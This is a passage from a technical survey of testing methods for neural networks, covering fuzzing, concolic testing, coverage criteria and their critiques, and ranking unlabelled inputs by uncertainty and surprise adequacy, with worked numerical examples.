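A fuzzer's running time depends heavily on how it recognises new behaviour. One method divides the range of every neuron into 1,500 sections and checks which sections each new image reaches. A run of 15,000 rounds with this method took six and a half days on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A simpler method uses only the last layer and measures how far an image lies from the average training image of its class. The same run took 126 minutes with this method, and its test images reached at least as many neuron sections as those from the slower method.

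The team's experiments produced about 1.5 million misclassified images from roughly 54,000 seeds, or 28 per seed, so many of them must be close variants of one another. Retraining on some of these images raised the average accuracy on others from 3% to 80%. Both groups came from the same seeds and the same kinds of alteration, such as blur and fog, so the gain shows that the networks learned to handle those alterations, but is much weaker evidence about conditions the fuzzer never tried. Accuracy on the original test images stayed nearly the same, but those images were also the seeds, so the retraining data included altered copies of them.

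### Concolic testing: solve for the next input

Fuzzing is not guaranteed to reach a particular behaviour, as Huang and colleagues note. Random changes may never activate a specific neuron, for example. Concolic testing instead tries to calculate an input that will activate it. The name combines "concrete", for running a program on actual inputs, and "symbolic", for treating the input as an unknown and solving for it.

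*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for networks with ReLU neurons. As long as the same ReLU neurons stay on, the network reduces to multiplication and addition, so linear programming, a standard technique, can find the smallest change to the input that meets a given condition.

In each round, the search runs the network on the existing tests and finds the inactive neuron that came closest to switching on, along with the test where this happened. It then writes equations that keep that test's pattern of on and off neurons in all earlier layers but require the chosen neuron to be on. Any solution to these equations is a new test. If there is no solution, another pattern might still activate the neuron, but the search has to try it separately.

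A single calculation finds a failure in the small network from the first section, 1 − 20 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9). At the input (0.5, 0.5), the sum inside the neuron is −0.9, so the neuron is off. Suppose the tester requires a sum of at least 0.01 and wants the larger of the two input changes to be as small as possible. The solver then raises both inputs by 0.455. At (0.955, 0.955) the network outputs 1 − 20 · 0.01 = 0.8, although the right answer is 1. This failure is mild because the solver returns the nearest input that meets the condition, which is near the edge of the failing region. The worst failure is farther inside the region, at (1, 1).

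Sun and colleagues compared the neuron coverage of their tool, DeepConcolic, with that of DeepXplore. On MNIST, DeepConcolic activated 96% to 98% of the neurons, depending on how it measured the size of a change to an input, and DeepXplore activated 81% to 83%. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun's team allowed DeepConcolic up to 12 hours. The team left out the results for one combination of settings because the calculations were too slow.

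Few of DeepConcolic's tests made the network fail. When it aimed for neuron coverage, 14% of its MNIST tests changed the network's answer under one measure of the size of the input change, and 0.5% did under another. With two more demanding coverage targets, the share was at most 8% on either dataset. An input that activates a new neuron therefore usually doesn't change the network's answer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* argues that concolic testing is limited because its targets describe single neurons and capture little of what the network does.

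In the same study, Sun's team compared random testing with a guided search. They looked for pairs of similar images on which the network's values differed sharply, and measured the ratio of that difference to the difference between the images. For one digit image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while the guided search reached 10.38. The guided search didn't use gradients either, but tried small moves in various directions and kept those that raised the ratio.

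### Learning from earlier attempts

A search can also build a statistical model of which alterations are likely to work. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) present one such tool, BayesWarp, in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*. It starts from a correctly classified image, uses gradients to find the parts that most influence the network's answer, and changes only those parts. To keep the problem small, it lays a coarse grid over them and decides how much to brighten or darken each square. The grid is four by four for ImageNet photographs, so the search sets only 16 numbers instead of one for every pixel. For handwritten digits, the grid is a single square.

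BayesWarp picks a wrong class as its target, beginning with the one that already has the highest score. After each attempt, it updates a model that predicts how well any untried alteration would work and how uncertain that prediction is. It then draws 32 candidates at random and tries the one with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty. Including the uncertainty leads it to explore alterations whose effects are hard to predict. When the budget for one target class runs out, it moves to the next.

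The quantity to increase is λt − (1 − λ)o, where t is the score of the target class, o is the score of the original class, and λ = t/(t + o). Duan's team describe λ as an adaptive weight that shifts the effort from lowering o to raising t as the search goes on. But substituting λ gives

(t² − o²)/(t + o) = t − o,

so the weight cancels out. BayesWarp simply increases the gap between the two scores, much as DeepXplore does with the scores of two models.

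With 100 seeds per dataset and 10,000 alterations per seed, BayesWarp found failures in all six tested models. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found failures from every seed. On MNIST, it found them from 33% to 49% of the seeds, compared with 21% to 24% for ADAPT, an earlier tool guided by neuron coverage. BayesWarp also found more failures than the earlier tools in every comparison. For example, on a ResNet50 network for ImageNet, its three versions found between 5,115 and 6,236 failures, while the best earlier tool found 4,392. BayesWarp also activated fewer neurons than the earlier tools.

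A failure here means that the model's prediction for an altered image differs from its prediction for the seed. Duan and colleagues call these failures violations of stability rather than correctness. The model classified the seeds correctly, so a changed prediction is an error only if the altered image still shows the same thing. To check this, the team compared each altered image with its seed using CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. For BayesWarp, 71% of the failures had a similarity of at least 0.8, compared with 32% to 58% for the earlier tools. The check is helpful but isn't conclusive, because two similar images can have different correct labels.

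Duan's team also replaced the statistical model with random choices to see how much it contributed. The random version found 95% fewer failures, but its count is exactly 5% of the full version's for all six models, to the last printed digit. Six separate experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so the size of the effect remains doubtful until someone repeats the test.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, guide the search using the neurons most responsible when a small disturbance of the input increases the model's error. They estimate each neuron's share of the responsibility by setting its activation to zero, alone and together with others, and measuring how the error changes. Their tool, DeepSensor, then searches for inputs that activate as many of these neurons as possible. It adjusts a group of candidate inputs together, moving each one towards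 the best input that any of them has found. The team report finding about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier tools did.

### What gradients buy, and what they cost

A gradient's main advantage is that it gives the effect of every input number at once. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A tester who can see only the outputs could estimate the same gradient by changing one number at a time, but a single step would take 150,528 extra runs, or more than four hours at a tenth of a second per run. Pei and colleagues report that running VGG-16, one of their ImageNet models, and computing its gradient takes about 0.12 seconds in total.

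Gradients give less of an advantage when the tester allows only a few kinds of change. With one brightness setting or 16 grid squares, an output-only search can try a good part of the possibilities, and it doesn't need permission to look inside the model. Gradients help most when a search can change many pixels independently, but such a search is also the most likely to produce noise that no camera would record.

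There is little direct evidence on whether following gradients finds more failures than making random changes. Pei's team found that DeepXplore's inputs activated 34% more neurons on average than randomly chosen test images, but they did not compare the number of failures it found with the number found by random changes that followed the same rules. The methods that most clearly beat random search, in the experiments on NaN errors, compressed models and sharp differences, all used feedback from the network but no gradients. So there is better evidence for using feedback of some kind than for using gradients in particular.

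A gradient search also makes little progress where the gradient is close to zero. In the two-model example, both models give the seed (5, 0) a score of 0.99995. The slope of σ is almost zero there, so the same step of size 10 moves x₂ by 0.0009 instead of 2.1, while the models disagree only once x₂ passes 10. A search that follows the scores is therefore slowest where the models are most confident, and a tester looking for confident errors may have to use the values before the softmax or σ function is applied. ReLU neurons that are off cause a similar problem for DeepXplore's coverage term, since their gradient is zero.

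Even where the gradient is useful, it gives only the best small change from the current input. If the score gets better before it gets worse on the way to a failure, the search may not find that failure from that seed. More seeds help, as does the randomness in fuzzing and in BayesWarp, but DeepXplore will not report a mistake that all its models share, however many seeds it uses.

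## Does activating more of a network's neurons make a test suite better?

DeepXplore and DeepConcolic rely on the assumption that a test suite gets better as it activates more neurons. Since 2019, researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly, mainly on small image classifiers. The results are mostly discouraging, although several of the experiments measure something that coverage, the share of neurons activated, may never have been meant to predict.

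### What the criteria count

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold t. For a set of neurons N and a test suite T,

NC = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

The numerator counts the neurons that at least one test activates, so adding a test can never lower coverage. The DeepXplore paper describes this count in its text, but its formula has "for all x". Taken literally, the formula counts only the neurons that every test activates, so adding a test could never raise the score. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeat the misprint in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*.

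Later criteria are more demanding. Several start from the range of each neuron's output on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached) / (k · |N|).

Boundary coverage looks outside the range. If the tests drive U neurons above their highest training value and L neurons below their lowest, then

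NBC = (U + L) / (2 · |N|).

Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper count, U / |N|. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. The top-k patterns measure is the number of different combinations of these most active neurons that the suite produces.

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion from safety-critical software. Suppose an alarm should sound if the engine is running and a door is open. MC/DC requires two tests that differ only in the door and give different results, and another such pair for the engine. In the neural version, a neuron in one layer corresponds to the alarm, and the neurons in the layer before it correspond to the door and the engine. A pair of tests covers two connected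 neurons if both change between the tests while the rest of the earlier layer does not. For each neuron, "change" can mean switching on or off (a change of sign) or a large change in value, which gives four variants.

The same tests can score very differently on these criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for the standard 10,000 test images on two classifiers, LeNet-5 for handwritten digits and ResNet20 for small photographs.

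| Criterion | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 74% | 99% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67% | 14% |
| K-multisection, 10 sections | 91% | 99% |
| K-multisection, 1,000 sections | 59% | 71% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 82% | 65% |
| Boundary | 0.58% | 5.55% |
| Strong activation | 1.16% | 6.46% |
| MC/DC, sign–sign | 11% | 25% |
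| MC/DC, value–value | 15% | 99.6% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reverses which network looks better tested. In Li and colleagues' experiments at a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose with the number of layers in the LeNet family but fell in the VGG family. A developer therefore can't conclude much from a coverage figure of, say, 80% without knowing what is normal for that network and threshold.

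### Full coverage from two tests

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a test suite has two tests. The first test activates neurons 1 and 2, and the second activates neurons 3 and 4. Together they reach 100% neuron coverage, but they exercise only two of the 2⁴ = 16 possible on/off patterns. They miss any failure that occurs only when neurons 1 and 3 are on together, as with the red-nosed clown in the first section.

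A single test that activates all four neurons would also score 100%. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving model with one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs. One photograph that contains both covers both neurons. Adding a photograph of a stop sign on an empty road would then not increase coverage, so a search for coverage could leave it out.

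Dividing each neuron's range more finely doesn't solve this. With 1,000 sections per neuron, the four neurons have 4,000 sections and a trillion combinations of sections. Every test reaches one section of each neuron, so 1,000 tests could cover all 4,000 sections. In principle, 1,000 tests could be enough even for a million neurons. In practice a tester needs far more, because nobody can set the neurons independently. But the criterion doesn't require any particular combination.

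MC/DC does better on this example. All four neurons change between the two tests, so no neuron changes alone and the suite gets no MC/DC coverage. To satisfy the sign-based version, a tester could use one input with every neuron off and four inputs that each switch on one neuron, provided the next layer responds each time. Those inputs produce only five of the 16 patterns, and none has neurons 1 and 3 on together. Counting top-k patterns does give credit for new combinations, but a network with ten layers of 100 neurons has about 10³⁷ possible patterns for k = 2, so no tester could get close to the maximum.

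### The case for coverage

Neuron coverage can still be useful. Statement coverage has the same weakness in ordinary software, where a program can fail on a combination of branches that the tests have only taken separately, yet programmers find it useful. Neuron coverage also needs no labels, so a tester can compute it on any collection of inputs.

There is some evidence that coverage reveals gaps in a test suite that accuracy does not. Usman and colleagues built test suites of 800 images each, using one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. The model's accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5% on every suite, so it would not have revealed that nine digits were missing. Coverage was highest for the suite with all ten digits under 11 of the 14 criteria and settings the team tried. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was one of the exceptions, because images of a single digit already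 activated every neuron.

The same team replaced up to 10% of a suite of 1,000 ordinary images with adversarial ones. Ten of the 14 settings then gave higher coverage. They repeated this with images that contained a backdoor trigger, a small white square that made a deliberately corrupted model output "7". Only five settings then gave higher coverage, and four gave lower. The five included boundary and strong activation coverage, which makes sense if the trigger pushes some neurons beyond their ordinary range.

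Coverage may also be more useful alongside other measures than alone. Yan et al. (2020) found that structural coverage criteria complement non-structural ones. Surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those seen on the training data, is usually classed as non-structural. Testers use both kinds of criteria to decide which inputs to label first.

### What happens when a search raises coverage

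Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of neuron coverage as a goal. They took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over a layer's neurons. They varied this term's weight, λ, and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites for eight models: four digit classifiers, two photograph classifiers and two steering models. Every suite had 100 images, so none could gain coverage just by being larger.

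For each suite, they measured neuron coverage and three other properties. Defect detection was the share of altered images that fooled the model. They measured naturalness with two automatic scores that compare images by the features another network extracts. Output impartiality was how evenly the model's answers spread over the classes. For each property, they then calculated 64 correlations with coverage, across models, attacks, thresholds and, for naturalness, the two scores.

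| Property | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations of any strength, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Output impartiality | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada's team conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. Their results refute the idea that higher coverage reliably goes with more failures, but they are weaker evidence that raising coverage does harm. Only one of the 33 negative correlations between coverage and defect detection was strong. With the threshold above 0, the average correlation for each attack was between −0.08 and 0.09, which is close to no relationship.

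The design also makes a negative result likely, because a search with any second goal has less freedom to pursue the first. The average share of images that fooled the model fell from 65% with no coverage term to 35% with the largest λ. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar drawback. So these experiments are good evidence against adding coverage to a search for failures, but weaker evidence about whether a suite with high coverage is bad.

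The result on naturalness is more convincing because one of the two scores got worse in most settings and never improved strongly. In one comparison, a suite with 0.33 coverage was about 29 times as far from the original images, by that score, as one with 0.29 coverage. The team also ran the original DeepXplore and DeepTest tools and found that many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their steering labels.

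Most correlations between coverage and output impartiality were positive, as was the average for every attack and threshold, so they don't support the team's summary that coverage biases the predictions. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. It started with 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, all of which the model classified correctly. After the search raised coverage by about 40%, the model labelled 45% of the images "8". Images of eights activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so the search could raise coverage by making all the images look more like eights.

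### Robustness and retraining

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage predicts how robust a model is. They trained 25 image classifiers, then retrained each on three sets of adversarial images, which gave them 100 models. They compared eight coverage criteria with scores such as CLEVER, which estimates how much an attacker must alter an input to change the model's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation, also weak, was for strong activation coverage on one of the two datasets.

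This part of the study kept the test images fixed and varied the model. It therefore shows that a model is not more robust just because the standard test images activate more of its neurons. A tester usually has one model and must choose the tests. Dong's team came closer to that situation in a second comparison, which examined whether the tests that raised coverage most also improved the model most after retraining. They found no positive relationship for any criterion, and a negative one for top-k coverage on the small photographs.

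*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that early tools seemed to find more failures as coverage rose because they were searching for adversarial inputs. The finer criteria divide the space of activations into small cells. Adversarial inputs turn up throughout this space, while natural inputs are sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial inputs will therefore find them almost anywhere it looks, and will cover new cells along the way. Coverage and failures then rise together, but a tool that ignored coverage could have found as many failures.

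Later experiments fit this explanation. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks that ignore coverage. The attacks made the models fail significantly more often than DeepHunter did. Yang's team also split DeepHunter's failing images into those that activated new neurons and those that did not, and retrained models on each group. The two sets of retrained models did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures. BayesWarp's results, in the previous section, are consistent with these findings.

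But Yang and colleagues also found evidence in favour of coverage-guided tools. Retraining on images from the gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, and even reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures from the gradient attacks either. DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which the gradient attacks can't do, so the team repeated the test with DeepHunter limited to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. Retraining still did not repair the failures.

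A tester who uses only gradient attacks will therefore miss some weaknesses that DeepHunter finds, but it's less clear that coverage is the reason. Changing the brightness of a whole picture is different from adjusting each pixel separately within a small limit, and this difference alone could explain why retraining on one kind of failure doesn't help with the other. To credit coverage, someone would have to run DeepHunter with the same alterations but no coverage guidance, and show that it then misses failures.

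### A criterion without thresholds

Neuron coverage depends heavily on an arbitrary threshold and ignores how neurons vary together. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion called neural coverage, or NLC, to fix both problems. It uses covariance, which is positive if two neurons' outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relationship. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons,

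NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. A higher score should mean that the tests produce more varied activations.

The four-neuron example shows a problem with this formula. Suppose an active neuron outputs 1 and an inactive one outputs 0. With the two tests from before, every variance is 0.25 and every covariance is 0.25 or −0.25, so NLC is 0.25. A suite that exercises all 16 patterns once has the same variances, but its covariances are all zero, so its NLC is 0.0625. The suite with two patterns scores four times as high as the suite with all of them, because correlations between neurons raise NLC and the complete suite has none.

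Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critique presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, found a different fault. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests make it output +5 and −5, and the variance drops to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so it can't have tested less, yet its score is lower.

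Yuan's team had noticed this, so they updated the score only when a new test raised it. But then the score depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests have no effect. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. On small photographs, the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest, and on ImageNet up to 10.42% below. A tester comparing two suites whose scores differ by 5% could find that either one scores higher, depending on the shuffle.

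NLC also has no upper limit, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Its formula adds up all the layers, but the last layer accounted for over 89% of the total in every network that Kim's team examined. The team suggests reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill.

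The determinant ranks the four-neuron suites correctly, giving zero for the two-pattern suite and about 0.004 for the complete one. It would be awkward to use on real networks, though, because it is also zero whenever one neuron never changes or the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. Kim's team acknowledge that it can still fall when a tester adds tests.

### Coverage on language models

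Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with fewer layers and neurons than current systems. In the main recent test on text, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several criteria, including NLC, on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They measured how much coverage rises when a suite gains inputs on which the model fails, and compared this with the rise from adding noisy inputs, which many earlier studies did not do.

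The failing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, so most of the extra coverage comes from the inputs being new rather than from the network getting them wrong. This fits the argument in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. It also makes the older results on adversarial images, including Usman's, harder to interpret, because adversarial images are new inputs too.

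The criteria did better as measures of variety. Coverage tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, and how many categories the inputs included in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation raised the number of failing inputs slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Recording every neuron in a large model takes a lot of computing time, and a tester could probably gain more by using that time to run extra tests.

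Some coverage criteria are impractical on large models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) left out k-multisection and boundary coverage because measuring every neuron's range over the training data would take too long. With the criteria they tested, they found that ordinary and attack queries produce different coverage.

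### Does coverage at least show what remains untested?

Kim and colleagues object to how Yuan's team evaluated NLC, and their objection applies to much of the research above. Yuan's team assumed that a good criterion must score a suite of adversarial images higher than the ordinary test set, because such images reveal more faults. Kim's team reply that coverage and fault detection are different goals. A suite of only strange inputs may cause many failures and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested, in which case its coverage should be low.

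Kim's team also questions whether Yuan's team could tell strong suites from weak ones. Yuan's team had counted a suite of images as weak if they contained adversarial noise too faint to change the model's answers. Kim's team made 101 faulty versions of a network by imitating common development mistakes. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them, and images with this faint noise detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the noisy images are better, but they clearly have some value as tests.

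If Kim's team are right about the goals, some of the negative results are less convincing. Harel-Canada's team scored a suite by the share of its images that fooled the model. Statement coverage could easily do badly by that measure too, because running more of a program's statements doesn't make each test more likely to fail. Programmers use statement coverage to find code that no test has run.

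An inactive neuron can likewise prove that part of the network is untested, as in the small network from the first section. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on every test, a developer could replace its outgoing weights with any other numbers without changing the network's output on any test.

But this proof requires a threshold of 0, and at that threshold real suites leave few neurons uncovered. In Harel-Canada's study, 100 images activated 86% of the neurons on average. In Usman's study, a tester with images of only one digit would have had full coverage and no warning that the other nine digits were missing. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves many neurons uncovered, but those neurons may have contributed to the output on every test, so the proof no longer applies. The proof is also hard to apply to many language models, because their activation functions are smooth and rarely output exactly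 0.

The finer criteria also leave many targets uncovered, but these gaps are much weaker clues. If the tests have made a neuron output 0.50 and 0.52, a missing section around 0.51 is probably harmless. Other targets are impossible to reach. A ReLU neuron can't output less than 0, so if it output 0 on any training input, no test can push it below its training range. In Usman's results for LeNet-5, boundary coverage is exactly half of strong activation coverage, which means none of the 10,000 images pushed any neuron below its range.

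So Kim's argument supports coverage only in part. If a suite has lower coverage than another on the same network, that is a reasonable warning that it is narrow, and the results on digits and text support this use. But high coverage is not evidence that little remains untested, because the criteria mostly ignore combinations of neurons, which rare failures may depend on. A tester with labels can also check for missing classes by counting the labels, without looking inside the network.

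It is still unclear whether coverage adds anything beyond such simple checks, because few experiments have measured the faults that a suite misses. Kim's team recommend using real or deliberately inserted faults and comparing nested suites, in which each suite contains the one before. Nested suites alone would not answer the question, because adding tests never lowers the number of faults found or the neuron coverage, so the two would rise together even if coverage were no more informative than the number of tests. A fairer experiment would check whether, among many suites of the same size, those with lower coverage miss more faults.

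## Which unlabelled inputs is a network most likely to get wrong?

Suppose a tester has 10,000 new photographs and can label only 500 of them. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, 500 random photographs will contain about 25 failures, while a perfect selection would contain about 500. The difference matters because labelling takes a lot of work. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 people about nine years.

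The tester needs a score for each input that doesn't depend on a label and tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Test prioritisation means sorting the inputs by this score and labelling the highest-scoring ones first. Neuron coverage is of little use for this because it describes a whole test suite, and under several criteria nearly all individual inputs get the same score.

### Four measures of uncertainty

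The cheapest measures use only a classifier's softmax scores. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the scores of the classes, p₍₁₎ for the highest score and p₍₂₎ for the second highest. Four common measures are:

- Maximum softmax: 1 − p₍₁₎
- Margin: 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎)
- DeepGini: 1 − Σ pᵢ²
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

All four are close to 0 when one class has nearly the whole score, and reach their maximum when all classes have the same score. DeepGini is the probability that two labels drawn at random, in proportion to the softmax scores, would differ.

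| Softmax scores | Maximum softmax | Margin | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Every measure ranks the third input last, but they differ in how they rank the other two. Maximum softmax and margin rank (0.5, 0.5, 0) first because its top two classes are tied. DeepGini and entropy rank (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) first because its scores are spread over more classes.

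If softmax scores were accurate probabilities, maximum softmax would give the best possible order. The model would be wrong about the first input 50% of the time and about the second 40%. DeepGini's 0.56 would be the error rate of a classifier that picked its label at random in proportion to the scores, which real classifiers don't do. But softmax scores are often inaccurate as probabilities, so only an experiment can show which measure works best. With two classes, all four measures give the same order because one score determines the other.

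### How early does a ranking find the failures?

The standard way to grade a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n inputs with k failures at positions o₁ to oₖ,

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(k · n) + 1/(2n).

If a ranking of ten inputs puts the only two failures in positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If it puts them in positions 9 and 10, the APFD is 1 − 19/20 + 1/20 = 0.10.

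A random order scores 0.5 on average, and reversing an order turns a score of 0.10 into 0.90. The highest possible score is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.90 in this example and only 0.75 when half the inputs are failures. A low APFD on a difficult test set may therefore be close to the best any ranking could do. Feng's team rescaled their results so that a perfect order scores 1, but many papers don't. The unscaled results below are percentages, so 0.85 appears as 85. A gain of one point means the failures come earlier by 1% of the list on average.

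### Simple measures match elaborate ones

Feng's team compared DeepGini with rankings based on coverage. On handwritten digits, DeepGini had a rescaled APFD of 0.98, and the best coverage ranking had 0.66. Ranking by top-k coverage scored 0.02, which is almost the worst possible score and hard to believe. Fewer than 100 of the 10,000 images were enough to reach the maximum coverage, so top-k coverage gave no basis for ordering the rest. A random order of those images would have given a score of about 0.5, so the 0.02 probably reflects how the team handled them.

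In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with their own code, testing 39 rankings. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews. They averaged the results for each task because chance events in training can affect the quality of a ranking.

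DeepGini clearly beat the coverage rankings again, but it did no better than the other uncertainty measures. DeepGini, maximum softmax, margin and entropy all scored 98 on digits, 86 on clothing, 71 on photographs and 74 on film reviews, rounded to the nearest whole number. The differences between DeepGini, maximum softmax and entropy were not statistically significant. Most of the coverage rankings scored between 39 and 60, and top-k coverage scored 50 on digits.

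A more elaborate measure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times with different neurons randomly switched off and checks how much the answers vary. With 200 runs per input, it did slightly better than DeepGini when the test set included corrupted digits (91 versus 88), but much worse on film reviews (60 versus 74). It also took 221 seconds on the digits, compared with one second for DeepGini.

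These results made the highest softmax score a baseline that any new method should beat. Most methods still don't beat it consistently, and a comparison of 23 rankings four years later (described below) found the same.

### Confident errors

All four measures rank an input near the bottom if the network is confident about it. This makes sense for errors near a decision boundary, where two classes have similar scores. But a network can be confident about an input that is far from the boundary and unlike anything in its training data.

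A network with a single activation x shows how this happens. It learned from two inputs, a "no" at x = −1 and a "yes" at x = 1, and its score for "yes" is σ(4x). The table gives three new inputs, and its last column is the distance form of surprise adequacy, defined below.

| Input | Score for "yes" | Maximum softmax measure | Distance surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
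| x = 1.1 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| x = 10 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 4.5 |

The network is more confident about x = 10 than about its own training inputs, because the score keeps rising with distance from the boundary, even beyond the training data. Maximum softmax therefore ranks this input last, while distance surprise ranks it first. Neither ranking shows whether the network's answer is correct. "Yes" may well be right at x = 10, but the training data gives no evidence either way.

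### Three ways to measure surprise

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced the likelihood and distance forms of surprise adequacy. Both start from a record of the network's activations, usually in one layer, for every training input.

The likelihood form places a small bell-shaped curve on each training input's activations and averages the curves. The height of the result, f(x), is greater where training activations are more common, and

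LSA(x) = −ln f(x).

The distance form applies only to classifiers. It starts with the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as x, at a distance a from x. It then measures the distance b from that training input to the nearest one in any other class, and

DSA(x) = a / b.

In the table above, the nearest "yes" to x = 10 is at 1, so a = 9. The distance from that "yes" to the nearest "no" is b = 2, so a / b = 4.5. Dividing by b means that the same distance a gives a larger result where the classes lie close together.

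The Mahalanobis form, which the same researchers evaluate in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023), summarises the training activations by their average μ and covariance matrix C. For an input with activations z,

MDSA(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)).

C⁻¹ scales distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An activation 5 above average gives a surprise of 5 for the first neuron but only 0.5 for the second. The Mahalanobis form is much faster on large datasets because it doesn't compare each new input with every training input. In Weiss and Tonella's experiment, ranking the digits took one minute with the Mahalanobis form and almost 18 minutes with the distance form.

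Kim and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on more surprising inputs. But how useful surprise is depends on which layer the tester uses to measure it. When the researchers used surprise to detect adversarial images, the deepest layer worked best in only 17 of 57 cases. In one case, the adversarial digits were less surprising than the ordinary ones, so a tester who labelled the most surprising images first would have reached the adversarial ones late.

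On ordinary test data, surprise also ranked inputs less well than the outputs did. The distance form, the best version of surprise in Weiss and Tonella's study, scored 92 on digits, 77 on clothing, 61 on photographs and 66 on film reviews, which was 6 to 10 points below DeepGini. The gap was much smaller in more recent experiments on other networks, discussed below.

### Adding unfamiliarity to ambiguity

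In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to find both kinds of error with a method called DuFP. It uses the activations in the layer just before the output and needs the labelled training data as well as the network.

For each new input, DuFP measures how far it must go to reach a set share of the training examples in each class. Call this distance r for the class the network predicted and s for its strongest competitor. From these distances, DuFP estimates how densely the training examples of each class surround the input. If the classes are the same size and the layer has d neurons, the method's two scores are

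ambiguity = (r / s)ᵈ and atypicality ∝ rᵈ.

Ambiguity is high when the competing class is almost as close as the predicted one, and atypicality is high when even the predicted class is far away. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds the two results with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithm turns d into a constant factor, which the rescaling removes, so for classes of equal size the final ranking depends only on r and s.

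Consider a test set of three inputs:

| Input | r | s | Rescaled ambiguity | Rescaled atypicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Isolated | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.78 |
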